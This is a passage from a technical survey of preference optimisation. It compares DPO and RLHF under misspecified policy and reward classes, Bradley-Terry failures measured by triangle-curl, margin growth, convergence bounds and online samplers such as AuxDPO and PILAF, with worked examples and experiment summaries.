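Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy gives each response a third of the time. The trainable policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising θ moves probability from the second response to the first. Apart from a shared constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0.

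No value of θ fits all three pairs. Response 1's reward is 1 higher than response 3's, which requires βθ = 1, and 1 lower than response 2's, which requires βθ = −½. Response 2's reward is 2 higher than response 3's, which requires βθ = −2. The pair that people compared most often determines which of these requirements DPO satisfies. The table shows the results for β = 2 with unlimited labels.

| Comparisons in the data | θ | Probabilities of responses 1, 2, 3 | Average reward | Regularised value |
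|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all between 1 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.51, 0.19, 0.31 | 1.88 | 1.72 |
| Nearly all between 1 and 2 | −0.25 | 0.25, 0.42, 0.33 | 2.09 | 2.05 |
| Nearly all between 2 and 3 | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 2.42 | 1.89 |
| Equal numbers of each | −0.21 | 0.27, 0.41, 0.33 | 2.08 | 2.05 |
| *Reference policy* | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| *Best policy in the class* | −0.33 | 0.23, 0.45, 0.32 | 2.13 | 2.06 |

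In the first row, DPO sets θ close to 1/β. The probability of the best response drops from 33% to 19%, the second-best response becomes the most likely, and the average reward falls below that of the reference policy. The regularised objective, by contrast, is maximised at a negative θ, because near θ = 0 the KL penalty is negligible and a small shift towards response 2 raises the average reward.

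RLHF with an accurate reward model cannot make the average reward worse in this way. The reference policy belongs to the class and has zero penalty, so the best policy's regularised value is at least the reference policy's average reward. Because the penalty is never negative, the best policy's average reward is at least its regularised value.

The difficulties from the earlier sections are absent here. Labels are unlimited and follow the Bradley-Terry model, and optimisation is exact. Coverage is good because no policy can make a response more than three times as likely as the reference policy does. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage, which Song and colleagues needed for their guarantee, is not enough when the policy class is misspecified.

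It is harder to judge how serious the problem is for a real language model. The general analysis assumes a large β, which keeps the policy near the reference and makes the curved set of implicit rewards almost flat. The example does not need this approximation, and DPO fails in it at every β, but a policy with one parameter is an extreme case. Shi and colleagues show that the regularised suboptimality gap of a DPO policy is at most the largest error in its implicit reward differences, over all pairs. A policy class that fits nearly perfectly on every pair would therefore do little harm. But DPO keeps errors small only on the pairs that people often compare. In the first row of the table, the implicit reward of response 2 is 1 below that of response 3, when it should be 2 above.

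### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO. During training, it adds an offset δ(y) to each response's implicit reward when predicting people's choices, and adjusts these offsets together with the policy. The finished policy does not use the offsets.

Without a restriction, the offsets could explain all the labels and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that satisfy

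Σ_y π_ref(y) δ(y) ∇log π_ref(y) = 0,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. To a first approximation, adding such offsets to the true reward would not change which policy in the class maximises the regularised objective. They represent the part of the reward that the policy cannot act on.

In the example, the condition reduces to δ(1) = δ(2). Changing θ mainly moves probability between responses 1 and 2, so raising both their rewards equally gives almost no reason to change θ. AuxDPO can set both offsets to 1.5 and the offset of response 3 to zero. With βθ = −½, the totals are 1, 2 and 0, which match the true rewards apart from a constant. These totals fit every pair, so it no longer matters how often each pair is compared.

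A simulation of this case used 50 comparisons between responses 1 and 3 and five for each of the other pairs. DPO reached θ = 0.40 and an average reward of 1.90, below the reference policy's 2.00. AuxDPO reached θ = −0.50 and an average reward of 2.20. With ten comparisons for each pair, DPO reached θ = −0.43 and an average reward of 2.17, and AuxDPO's result was unchanged.

These values of θ are for β = 1, where the best policy in the class has θ close to −1. AuxDPO gets only halfway there because its condition is only a first approximation. A large move in θ also takes probability from response 3, the worst of the three, and the approximation leaves out this benefit. AuxDPO's regularised value of 2.12 is close to the attainable 2.15, but the gap illustrates why its guarantee requires a large β.

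The researchers tested AuxDPO on three language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B. They trained each model either on UltraFeedback or on part of the benchmark they tested it on. The benchmarks were RewardBench 2, which pairs good responses with bad ones, and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. They measured accuracy as how often a model gave the better response a higher probability than the worse one. AuxDPO improved on DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data. After training on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose by 14% with DPO and 32% with AuxDPO, relative to the starting model. Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy fell by 8% with DPO and rose by 18% with AuxDPO.

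They also had Llama-3.1-8B answer the MMLU-Pro questions itself. Before this training, it answered 25.4% correctly. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Training on MMLU-Pro questions raised it to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

These are large gains, but it is unclear whether they come from correcting misspecification. The theory applies the condition on δ to all possible responses, which far outnumber the parameters, so many different offsets satisfy it. In training, the researchers applied it to one small batch at a time. With billions of parameters, the few gradient vectors in a batch are almost certain to be linearly independent, in which case only zero offsets satisfy the condition exactly and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. The researchers avoided this by making the condition a soft penalty and adding a term that keeps the offsets away from zero,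 so the offsets in the experiments are not quite the ones in the theory.

In a more direct test of the explanation, the researchers froze parts of the models so that training could change only a quarter, half or three quarters of the layers, or only small additions to the last layer. They report that AuxDPO did much better than DPO in the most restricted settings, as one would expect if a limited policy class were the cause. It also helped when they trained the whole model, where the class is least restricted. None of these experiments included RLHF, so they do not show whether AuxDPO reaches the policy it was designed to find. AuxDPO also needs more memory. In the runs with the 8-billion-parameter model, most processors used about 82 gigabytes each, compared with 29 for DPO.

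### When the reward model may be inadequate too

RLHF did better in the one-parameter example because its reward model could represent the true reward. Shi and colleagues also drop that assumption. They compare the regularised values that RLHF and DPO reach, with unlimited data and exact optimisation, in all four combinations of adequate and inadequate policy and reward classes.

| | Policy class contains π∗ | Policy class lacks π∗ |
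|---|---|---|
| **Reward class contains r∗** | Both methods find π∗ | RLHF does at least as well as DPO |
| **Reward class lacks r∗** | DPO does at least as well as RLHF | Equal if the two classes match; otherwise either can win |

When the policy class is too weak but the reward class is adequate, RLHF learns r∗ exactly and finds the best policy available, so DPO can at most equal it. An example with three responses, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, shows that DPO can do worse. The policy class is equivalent to the one in the previous example. Comparisons between responses 1 and 3 push θ up, and comparisons between responses 2 and 3 push it down equally hard, so DPO stays at the reference policy for any β. With β = 0.1, the regularised value of that policy is 0.67. RLHF moves θ far in one direction, which gives up one of the good responses but almost eliminates the bad one, and reaches a value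 of 0.89. An unrestricted policy would reach 0.96.

Gopalan and colleagues call this example degenerate because it depends on an exact symmetry between two rewards. Their own example shows that DPO can also move in the wrong direction.

If the reward model is restricted instead and the policy is tabular, the reward model has to score response 3 exactly halfway between the other two. By the same symmetry, it learns to give all three the same score, so RLHF returns the reference policy, with a value of 0.67. DPO has no such restriction and finds π∗, with a value of 0.96. Each method does well in the case where the model it fits to the labels is flexible enough.

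If both classes are inadequate but define the same rewards, the two methods again fit the same function to the same labels and return the same policy. If the classes differ in size, the method with the larger class does not always return the better policy. In one of the constructions, the only reward in the class ranks response 1 above response 3 and response 3 above response 2, although responses 1 and 2 are equally good. The policy that RLHF builds on this false ranking concentrates on response 1, so it gives response 3, the bad one, 24% of the time instead of 33%. By luck, its regularised value is 0.73, above DPO's 0.67.

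In another construction, a larger reward class leads RLHF to a worse policy than DPO, but the two policies' values differ by only about 0.000005, so the result has almost no practical importance. These examples rule out a general theorem about which method does better when both classes are inadequate, but they give little evidence of how often each outcome occurs.

The case that favours RLHF is probably more common for real language models. The probability of an early token depends on everything that may follow, as the previous section explained, and a reward model need not represent this dependence. Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is therefore more prone to misspecification than a reward model of the same size. But developers have often used reward models much smaller than their policies, so the opposite case is also possible. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, used a 6-billion-parameter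 reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

### Tests of the four cases

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, using an existing reward model for harmlessness as the true reward. They used the following settings:

- **Adequate reward model:** RLHF used the true reward itself.
- **Weak reward model:** They trained a reward model on preference data but allowed only its last block and output layer to change.
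- **Adequate policy:** They trained the whole language model.
- **Weak policy:** They froze the first half of its blocks.

These tests used online DPO, in which the policy generates new responses during training. The preference probabilities for those responses were exact, computed from the true reward.

RLHF did better when only the policy was weak, and DPO did better when only the reward model was weak. DPO also did better when both were weak, which the researchers attribute to the reward model being the weaker of the two. When both were adequate, RLHF's advantage grew as the researchers multiplied the rewards by larger factors. They attribute this to online DPO's objective departing further from the regularised objective when rewards are larger.

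The results agree with the theory, though the experimental design made some of them likely. In the case that favoured RLHF, RLHF trained directly on the score used to evaluate it. In the case that favoured DPO, RLHF learned its reward from limited data, while DPO received exact preference probabilities. That difference in information could produce the same result even if the weak reward model were flexible enough. We also cannot check whether the fully trained GPT-2 can represent π∗.

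### A bound that can favour DPO

Nika and colleagues also consider the case where policies are still log-linear but the true reward is outside their class of linear rewards. They define ε_app as the largest error that the best linear reward makes on any response. This error adds 2ε_app to RLHF's bound, and more data does not reduce that term. For example, if the best linear reward is wrong by up to 0.05, the bound on the loss of true reward never falls below 0.1.

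DPO's bound gains a different term, the smaller of

2ε_app and a constant times β · KL(π_θ∗ ‖ π∗),

where π_θ∗ is the best log-linear approximation to π∗. They propose setting β in proportion to 1/√n. If the KL divergence stays bounded, DPO's extra error then shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate, while RLHF's remains.

The analysis also requires π∗ to be log-linear. The best log-linear approximation of π∗ is then π∗ itself, so the KL divergence is zero and DPO has no extra error to reduce. This is the weak-reward case of Shi and colleagues, in which the policy has features that the reward model lacks. The result does not show that lowering β can make up for an inadequate policy class. In the example with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, DPO gives the bad response a third of the time however small β is.

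### Preferences that no reward explains

The analysis so far assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model for some true reward. If no such reward exists, π∗ is undefined, but we can still ask how accurately DPO predicts people's choices.

The Bradley-Terry assumption fails when preferences form a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. According to Raheja and Pochhi, cycles appear when different qualities decide different comparisons. The assumption can also fail when the order is consistent. Suppose response 1 beats response 2, response 2 beats response 3, and response 1 beats response 3, each with probability 0.7. In the Bradley-Terry model, a win rate of 0.7 means a reward difference of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.847. The first two win rates therefore imply that response 1 has a reward 1.69 higher than response 3 and beats it 84.5% of the time. People choose it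 only 70% of the time, so no set of three rewards fits all three win rates.

Pooling people with different tastes can have the same effect. Suppose half of the annotators assign rewards of 3, 0 and 0 to three responses, and the other half assign 3, 3 and 0. Each group follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In the pooled data, response 1 beats response 2 in 73% of comparisons, and response 2 beats response 3 equally often. If a Bradley-Terry model with a single reward function fitted those rates, response 1 would beat response 3 in 88% of comparisons, but it does so in 95%. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise choices are not enough to identify the mixture of tastes, which requires rankings of at least three responses.

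Chen and colleagues proved that when no reward fits the preferences, DPO's solution depends on which pairs people compare, even for a tabular policy. Suppose response 1 beats response 2 with probability 0.7, response 2 beats response 3 with probability 0.9, and response 1 beats response 3 with probability 0.6. These preferences consistently rank the responses 1, 2, 3. But if nearly all the comparisons involve response 3, the fitted rewards put response 1 above response 3 by 0.41 and response 2 above response 3 by 2.20. DPO then predicts that response 1 beats response 2 only 14% of the time, which reverses their true order.

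### Measuring the failure with triangle-curl

There is an exact test for whether a reward exists. Let f(y, y′) be the log-odds that y beats y′, which is log(p/(1 − p)) for a win probability of p. If f is a difference of rewards, the sum around any three responses cancels:

f(y₁, y₂) + f(y₂, y₃) + f(y₃, y₁) = 0.

Conversely, if every such sum is zero, we can choose any response y₀, and the reward r(y) = f(y, y₀) reproduces all the log-odds. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) derives the equivalent condition for cycles of any length. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examines when a dataset is compatible with the Bradley-Terry model.

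In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) turn this condition into a measure of how badly the Bradley-Terry model fails. They call the sum around three responses the curl, and define the triangle-curl as the average squared curl when all three responses are drawn independently from the same source as the compared responses. The triangle-curl is zero exactly when the model holds.

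They then bound the excess loss, which is the amount by which the lowest loss that DPO can reach exceeds that of a predictor free to give every pair its own probability. If the policy class is unrestricted, the excess loss is at most

(triangle-curl)/24.

The factor of 24 is the product of 3 and 8. The best approximation of the log-odds by reward differences has a mean squared error of one third of the triangle-curl, and the logistic loss rises by at most one eighth of the squared error. A restricted policy class adds another term to the bound, equal to one eighth of the mean squared distance between the best reward differences overall and the closest ones the class can represent.

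For the lower bound, suppose that all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. The excess loss is then at least

δ² · (triangle-curl)/6.

A nonzero triangle-curl therefore sets a lower bound that increasing model size cannot remove. The next table applies both bounds to three equally common responses, which have a consistent order in the first column and form a cycle in the second. In both columns, the favoured response in each pair wins 70% of comparisons.

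| | Consistent order | Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the curl for three different responses | 0.85 | 2.54 |
| Triangle-curl | 0.16 | 1.44 |
| Lower bound on excess loss (δ = 0.2) | 0.0011 | 0.0096 |
| Actual excess loss | 0.0056 | 0.055 |
| Upper bound on excess loss | 0.0066 | 0.060 |

The upper bound is close to the true value in both cases, and the misfit is about ten times as large for the cycle as for the consistent order. For the cycle, the best DPO can do is predict a 50% win rate in every comparison. For the consistent order, it predicts win rates of 64%, 64% and 76% instead of 70% each, so it still ranks the responses correctly.

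Even a small excess loss can matter for the policy when β is small. For example, in the consistent order with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the direct comparisons between responses 1 and 3 imply that the policy should give response 1 about 4,800 times as often as response 3. Combining the comparisons of 1 with 2 and 2 with 3 implies a ratio of about 23 million. DPO can fit only one ratio, and no true reward exists that would make either of these correct.

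### Three sources of error

For finite data, Wills and colleagues divide the bound on excess loss into three parts. They assume that a neural network produces the scores, that developers clip these to lie between −B and B, and that training finds the exact minimum of the empirical loss. The parts are:

1. **Limited capacity.** This part is proportional to (LN)^(−4a/d), where L and N measure the network's depth and width, d is the number of input dimensions, and a, at most 1, describes how smooth the best-fitting score is.
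2. **Structural error.** This is the triangle-curl divided by 24. Neither more data nor a larger network reduces it.
3. **Estimation error.** This comes from having only n comparisons. It falls as n grows but can rise with the size of the network.

If training stops short of the minimum, the remaining optimisation error adds a fourth part to the bound. This bound can also be converted into one on contextual preference accuracy, which measures how well DPO's implicit reward predicts people's choices.

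The division is more useful than the numbers it produces. With a = 1 and 1,000 input dimensions, halving the first part would require L times N to grow by a factor of 2^250. The third part is also large for realistic datasets. With scores between −1 and 1 and 10,000 comparisons, a 95% confidence bound includes at least 0.058 for estimation error, nearly nine times the structural term for the consistent order in the table. Making the two equal would take about 750,000 comparisons, even ignoring the complexity of the network.

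The size of the structural term in real preference data is an open question. Wills and colleagues leave methods for estimating triangle-curl to future work. Estimating it directly would require the win rates of all three pairs among the same three responses, but most datasets have one label per pair. The theory of Wills and colleagues also excludes pairs on which everyone agrees, because the log-odds are then infinite.

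### The same limit for reward models

RLHF has the same problem. Its reward model gives each response a single score, so the differences between scores also sum to zero around every triangle. Triangle-curl therefore sets the same floor on the reward model's loss, however large the model is. With unrestricted classes, both methods fit the same score differences to the labels and produce the same policy from them. A failure of the Bradley-Terry model alone therefore does not put DPO at a disadvantage relative to RLHF, although a misspecified policy class can.

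To avoid the limit, a method must work with preferences between pairs instead of individual scores. Raheja and Pochhi describe Nash learning from human feedback, which does this by treating training as a game between two policies, each trained to produce responses that people prefer to the other's. IPO's objective also uses win probabilities directly, although its loss still fits a difference between two implicit rewards.

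A preference model can also fit the data well and still give the wrong reward. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* considers annotators who sometimes fall back on a default, such as favouring concise answers or familiar formats, instead of weighing the responses carefully. If the default is systematic, their choices can fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, with a triangle-curl of zero. Both DPO and RLHF would then learn to satisfy the default, even on pairs where the same annotators would make the opposite choice if they thought carefully.

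## How fast training converges, and what freshly sampled responses change

Most of the results so far describe the policy that minimises DPO's loss. Training moves towards that minimum in steps and stops before reaching it, so the final policy also depends on the number and size of the steps. With only one label per pair, the loss may have no minimum at a finite margin, in which case the final policy depends heavily on when training stops.

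### The gradient of a single comparison

Let m be the policy's margin between the preferred and the rejected response. The gradient of the loss on that record is

−β σ(−m) [∇log π(preferred) − ∇log π(rejected)],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. Gradient descent moves the parameters the opposite way, which raises the first log-probability relative to the second. The factor σ(−m) is the weight of the record. It is 0.5 at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference policy and m = 0. It falls to 0.27 at m = 1, 0.05 at m = 3 and 0.00005 at m = 10. If the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order, the weight is above 0.5 and approaches 1 as the mistake grows.

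When a pair has many labels and a share p of them favour the first response, the average training update to the margin m is proportional to p − σ(m).

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, extend this to a response that appears in several pairs. According to their theorem, one gradient step raises the response's probability if it wins more often in the data than the implicit rewards predict, and lowers it if it wins less often. A response that appears in no pair keeps its probability.

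The theorem is exact only if each response's log-probability can change without affecting the others, which is impossible because probabilities sum to 1. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, nobody compared C and its logit never changed, but its probability still fell from 0.33 to 0.31.

In a language model, shared parameters cause larger side effects on other responses. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single preference pair, unrelated responses hardly changed, but a response similar in meaning to the preferred one became noticeably more likely. After one step on a whole dataset, many preferred responses became less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute this drop, called likelihood displacement, to interference between related responses.

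### Margins that keep growing

With one label per pair, every step raises the margin, by less each time because the weight shrinks.

For a tabular policy and an isolated pair, we can work out the growth from the gradient. Each step raises one logit by ηβσ(−m), where η is the learning rate, and lowers the other by the same amount. The margin rises by 2ηβ²σ(−m). If the steps are small and the margin starts at zero, then after t steps it satisfies

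m + e^m = 1 + 2ηβ²t.

When the margin m is large, e^m is much larger than the other terms, so m is close to log(2ηβ²t). Doubling the number of steps then adds about 0.7 to the margin, and multiplying it by ten adds about 2.3. The last two columns of the table show the factor, e^(m/β), by which the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one have risen since the start.

| Margin m | Training needed (2ηβ²t) | Predicted win rate | Rise in odds, β = 1 | Rise in odds, β = 0.1 |
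|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 3 | 22 | 95% | 20 | 10^13 |
| 5 | 152 | 99.3% | 148 | 5 × 10^21 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 3 × 10^43 |

If the true reward difference is 1, the margin passes the correct value in the first row and keeps growing, with nothing in the loss to show when this happens. The learning rate and the number of steps enter the formula only as a product, so doubling either has the same effect. Together they determine how far the policy moves from the reference policy, which β was meant to control. The policy can change quickly even when the margin grows slowly. With β = 0.1, taking ten times as many steps multiplies the odds by ten billion late in training.

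The margin grows logarithmically under plain gradient descent. It can grow faster with optimisers such as Adam, which divide each step by the recent size of the gradients. In a language model, one pair can also limit the growth of another pair's margin if the two have similar contrasts but opposite labels, as long as the model cannot distinguish them.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, point out that when a reward model labels the pairs and the higher score always wins, DPO also keeps raising the margin instead of aiming for the difference in scores. They select training pairs whose absolute score difference is large compared with the absolute value of the policy's current margin. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it did better when trained on the top 40% of pairs by this measure than on a random 40%. The selection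 skips pairs that the policy already separates well, but the loss on the remaining pairs still has no finite target.

A more direct remedy, if a reward model is available, is to replace each hard label with the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to it, given the reward model's scores for the two responses. The margin then converges to the difference between the scores.

### Bounds on the number of steps

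Nika and colleagues avoid unlimited margins by capping the length of the weight vector. Whenever a step of gradient descent takes the weights past the cap, the algorithm moves them back to the nearest permitted point, which is called projected gradient descent. For their log-linear policies and linear rewards, they bound the squared distance between the weights after t steps and the weights that minimise the empirical loss. Leaving out constants, the bounds are

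- (1/β)(1 − β/n)^t for DPO
- (1 − 1/n)^t for the reward model.

With β = 0.1 and n = 10,000 comparisons, DPO's bound halves about every 69,000 steps and the reward model's bound halves about every 6,900. Both are upper bounds, so they do not show that DPO takes ten times as long. Both step counts also far exceed what developers run in practice, because each step is a full pass over the dataset and developers rarely make more than a few passes.

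RLHF must also optimise the policy. For a modified policy-gradient method, Nika and colleagues prove that the remaining gap in regularised value at step t is at most of order e^(−(t−1))/β, a bound that shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 with each step. The proof assumes exact averages over all possible responses, which nobody can compute for a language model.

The tenfold difference between the first two bounds comes from the proofs. Suppose the policy and the reward model use the same features. The weights of DPO's implicit reward are then β times the change in the policy's weights since the start. A DPO gradient step with learning rate η/β² changes these implicit reward weights exactly as a step with learning rate η changes the reward model's weights. If both sets of weights start at zero and neither reaches its cap, DPO and the reward model have identical rewards after every step. Nika and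 colleagues let DPO's learning rate grow in proportion to 1/β². If both methods used the same learning rate, DPO's implicit rewards would move 100 times more slowly at β = 0.1, at least with plain gradient descent.

### Choosing pairs so that errors shrink faster

The choice of pairs affects how fast training converges even when it does not affect the solution. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) study this for a tabular policy in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*. They assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the trainer knows the exact gradient of the population loss, and that training starts at the reference policy. They track the error in the implicit reward difference for every pair of responses.

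If the trainer picks both responses uniformly at random, the error after T steps is at most 0.588^T. This is called linear convergence because each step multiplies the error by a constant, so the logarithm of the error falls along a straight line. Shi, Zhou and Du achieve quadratic convergence with two mixed samplers, one based on the true rewards and one on the policy's implicit rewards. Under quadratic convergence, each step roughly squares the error, which doubles the number of correct decimal places.

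| Steps T | Uniform sampling, 0.588^T | Mixed, implicit rewards, 0.611^(2^T − 1) | Mixed, true rewards, 0.5^(2^T − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.0006 | 0.00003 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000000005 |

The reason is the slope, σ′, of the logistic function σ. Training uses only the difference between the true and predicted win rates, p − σ(m). Near the solution, this difference is about σ′(m) times the error in the margin m. The slope is 0.25 for two equally good responses and 0.20 for responses whose rewards differ by 1, so the same error produces a weaker signal on the second pair, and no single learning rate suits both under uniform sampling.

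The mixed samplers pick each pair in proportion to 1/σ′, which equals

2 + e^d + e^(−d)

for a reward difference of d. A uniform sampler supplies the 2. For the other two terms, the trainer picks one response with probability proportional to e^r and the other with probability proportional to e^(−r), where r is the reward. The extra sampling cancels the slope, and with a suitable learning rate one step removes the whole first-order error. Only a remainder proportional to the squared error is left. With rewards between 0 and 1 the correction is small. It samples the most unequal pairs only 27% more often than ties.

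Only the version with implicit rewards is usable, because the true rewards are unknown. Shi, Zhou and Du also prove that uniform sampling cannot do better than linear convergence in general. Their example has three responses with rewards of 0, ⅓ and 1, and it covers every learning rate up to twice the one used in the theorems. None of the bounds in the table contain β, because the learning rate is again proportional to 1/β².

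Noise removes most of this advantage. If each gradient has random errors of scale s, with s below 1/576, the mixed samplers reduce the typical error to at most 14s after about log(1/s) steps. Convergence is now linear and stops at the noise level. With s = 0.001, the error is at most 0.014 after six steps. The version based on implicit rewards also has to discard some pairs with very large margins.

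Meeting the limit on s takes roughly a million comparisons per response at every step, even if the noise comes only from the labels. Shi, Zhou and Du have no matching lower bound for uniform sampling with noise, so they have not proved that uniform sampling does worse in that case. In their simulations, the mixed samplers still did better with noisy gradients, though the difference was clearer with exact ones.

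### The samplers in a language model

A language model has too many possible responses for uniform sampling, and most of them are gibberish. Shi, Zhou and Du therefore replace the uniform distribution with one based on the current policy. In their practical version, both responses in some pairs come from the current policy. For the other pairs, the trainer samples the first response with probability proportional to π^(3/2) π_ref^(−1/2) and the second with probability proportional to π^(1/2) π_ref^(1/2). The first formula exaggerates the changes training has made so far, and the second is the geometric mean of the current and reference policies. The trainer approximates both distributions by combining the two models' logits at each token.

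This makes the method a form of online DPO. Shi, Zhou and Du compared several sources of responses over three rounds, using the same prompts and computation budget. They used an existing reward model both to generate soft labels and to evaluate the results, so preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model by construction. The table gives win rates against the reference policy on test prompts after the third round, averaged over three random seeds.

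| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference policy (ordinary DPO) | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Both from the current policy | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| One from each | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% | 84.4% |

Most of the improvement over ordinary DPO came from using the current policy's responses, which added 5.0 points on Safe-RLHF and 4.5 on Iterative-Prompt. The mixed sampler added another 2.4 and 0.9 points, but the 0.9 is smaller than the spread between seeds, which was 1.7 points for the mixed sampler on that dataset. The ranking of the samplers also depended on when training stopped. After two rounds on Iterative-Prompt, taking one response from each policy was ahead of the mixed sampler, 80.3% to 77.7%.

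The comparison isolates the source of the responses well, but the same reward model supplied the labels and scored the results. Shi, Zhou and Du acknowledge that reward-model scores are not enough and that they lacked the resources to run public benchmarks.

### Making online DPO resemble reinforcement learning

A related sampler, called PILAF, brings the steps of online DPO close to those of RLHF. Shi and colleagues, the larger group that analysed the four cases of misspecification, define it as a mixture of two ways of drawing a pair:

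- The trainer draws both responses from the current policy π.
- The trainer draws one response with probability proportional to π^(1+β) π_ref^(−β) and the other with probability proportional to π^(1−β) π_ref^β.

The second option multiplies the current policy's probabilities by e^r̂ for one response and e^(−r̂) for the other, where r̂ is the implicit reward. With the right proportions, the sampler again picks pairs in proportion to 1/σ′, but starting from the current policy instead of the uniform distribution.

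That helps because DPO's gradient otherwise differs from that of the regularised objective. The objective's gradient is an average over the policy's own responses, and it pushes each response's log-probability in proportion to r∗ − r̂, the amount by which the true reward exceeds the implicit one. DPO's push on a pair depends on the difference between win rates, which makes it too small by a factor of about σ′. PILAF corrects for this factor. Shi and colleagues prove that the gradient of the online DPO loss then equals a rescaled gradient of the regularised objective, plus an error that depends on the squared differences between true and implicit rewards.

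The error vanishes as the implicit rewards become accurate, but it can be large early in training if the rewards are on a large scale. When training starts, all implicit rewards are zero, and the theorem's upper bound on the coefficient of the error term is 0.18 if true rewards range from 0 to 0.4, and 0.92 if they range from 0 to 1. For a range from 0 to 4, the bound is about 1,150, which is too large to guarantee anything. Shi and colleagues warn that training may converge slowly or diverge in such cases. This fits their GPT-2 experiment, in which RLHF's advantage over online DPO grew with the scale of the rewards.

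Whether fresh responses improve DPO depends on what the policy class and reward model can represent. Shi and colleagues give an example in which the policy class lacks π∗ but the reward model can represent r∗. There, online DPO with PILAF ends at the same value as offline DPO, below RLHF. If the policy and reward classes define the same set of rewards and that set lacks r∗, online DPO can beat both offline DPO and RLHF with a fixed reward model. Online sampling shifts the comparisons towards responses the policy gives, where accurate rewards matter most.

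### Fresh responses as a reply to poor coverage

Online sampling also addresses the problem of responses that people never compared. In the earlier example, people compared A with B but never with C, so a policy that gave C 90% of the time fitted the labels perfectly. With a fixed dataset, that mistake could last indefinitely. If the policy generates the next pairs, nearly all of them include C, and people's choices soon reveal its true reward.

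According to Chen and colleagues, five groups, including Guo and colleagues (2024) and Tajwar and colleagues (2024), have reported that training on newly generated responses does better than purely offline training. The results of Shi, Zhou and Du in the table above agree, and they used the same number of rounds and the same labeller for every method.

The correction works better for overrated responses than for underrated ones. The policy samples overrated responses often, so they get labelled, but a good response that it rarely samples may never be. Xie and colleagues (2024) proposed XPO to deal with this. As Shi, Zhou and Du describe it, XPO runs DPO in rounds and adds an optimistic bonus to the loss to encourage exploration. Xie and colleagues also proved a guarantee on the number of samples it needs.

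Whether a bonus is necessary depends on β. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, analyse a method without one. In each round it works as follows:

1. The current policy generates one response to a new prompt and the reference policy generates another.
2. A person picks the better of the two.
3. The algorithm refits the reward to all the labels so far by maximum likelihood.
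4. The exact regularised optimum for that reward becomes the next policy.

They prove that regret, the sum over all rounds of the policy's shortfall in regularised value, grows only like log T over T rounds. The average shortfall per round therefore falls almost as fast as 1/T. Earlier methods with this rate used bonuses, but in simulations the methods with and without bonuses performed about equally well.

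This is because the KL penalty limits how much a missed response can matter. With rewards between 0 and 1, π∗ makes no response more than e^(1/β) times as likely as the reference policy does. At β = 1, a response with a reference probability of one in a million has a probability of at most 2.7 in a million under π∗, so never finding it barely lowers the expected reward. At β = 0.1, its probability under π∗ can reach 2.2%. The bound that Wu and colleagues prove for general preferences also contains the factor e^(1/β), which is large when the penalty is weak, so in that case their result does not rule out that a bonus saves many labels. The bound is also stated in rounds of exact optimisation, not gradient steps.

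### How repeated rounds move the target

Developers who train in rounds often replace the reference policy as well. In the online algorithm that Kim and colleagues present as standard, each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, which changes the policy that training approaches.

Under the Bradley-Terry model with exact optimisation, each round multiplies the current probabilities by exp(r∗/β) and rescales them. After T rounds the policy is proportional to π_ref exp(T r∗/β), which is the regularised optimum for a penalty of β/T. Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore give the same policy as one round at β = 0.1. In the earlier example with three responses, the good response would have a probability of 99.993% after ten rounds at β = 1, compared with 53% after one.

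Chen and colleagues study a compromise in which the reference for each round is proportional to π^α π_ref^(1−α), where π is the latest policy and α lies between 0 and 1. Under the same assumptions, the closed form shows that the rounds converge to the regularised optimum for a penalty of β(1 − α), so an α of 0.9 makes the penalty ten times weaker. If α = 1, π_ref drops out and the policy moves towards always giving the best response. Chen and colleagues prove a similar collapse for a broader class of preferences with a consistent order, and they count it as a failure because the policy loses its variety. This outcome maximises reward if the labels are right, but it is not the optimum for the β that the developer chose.

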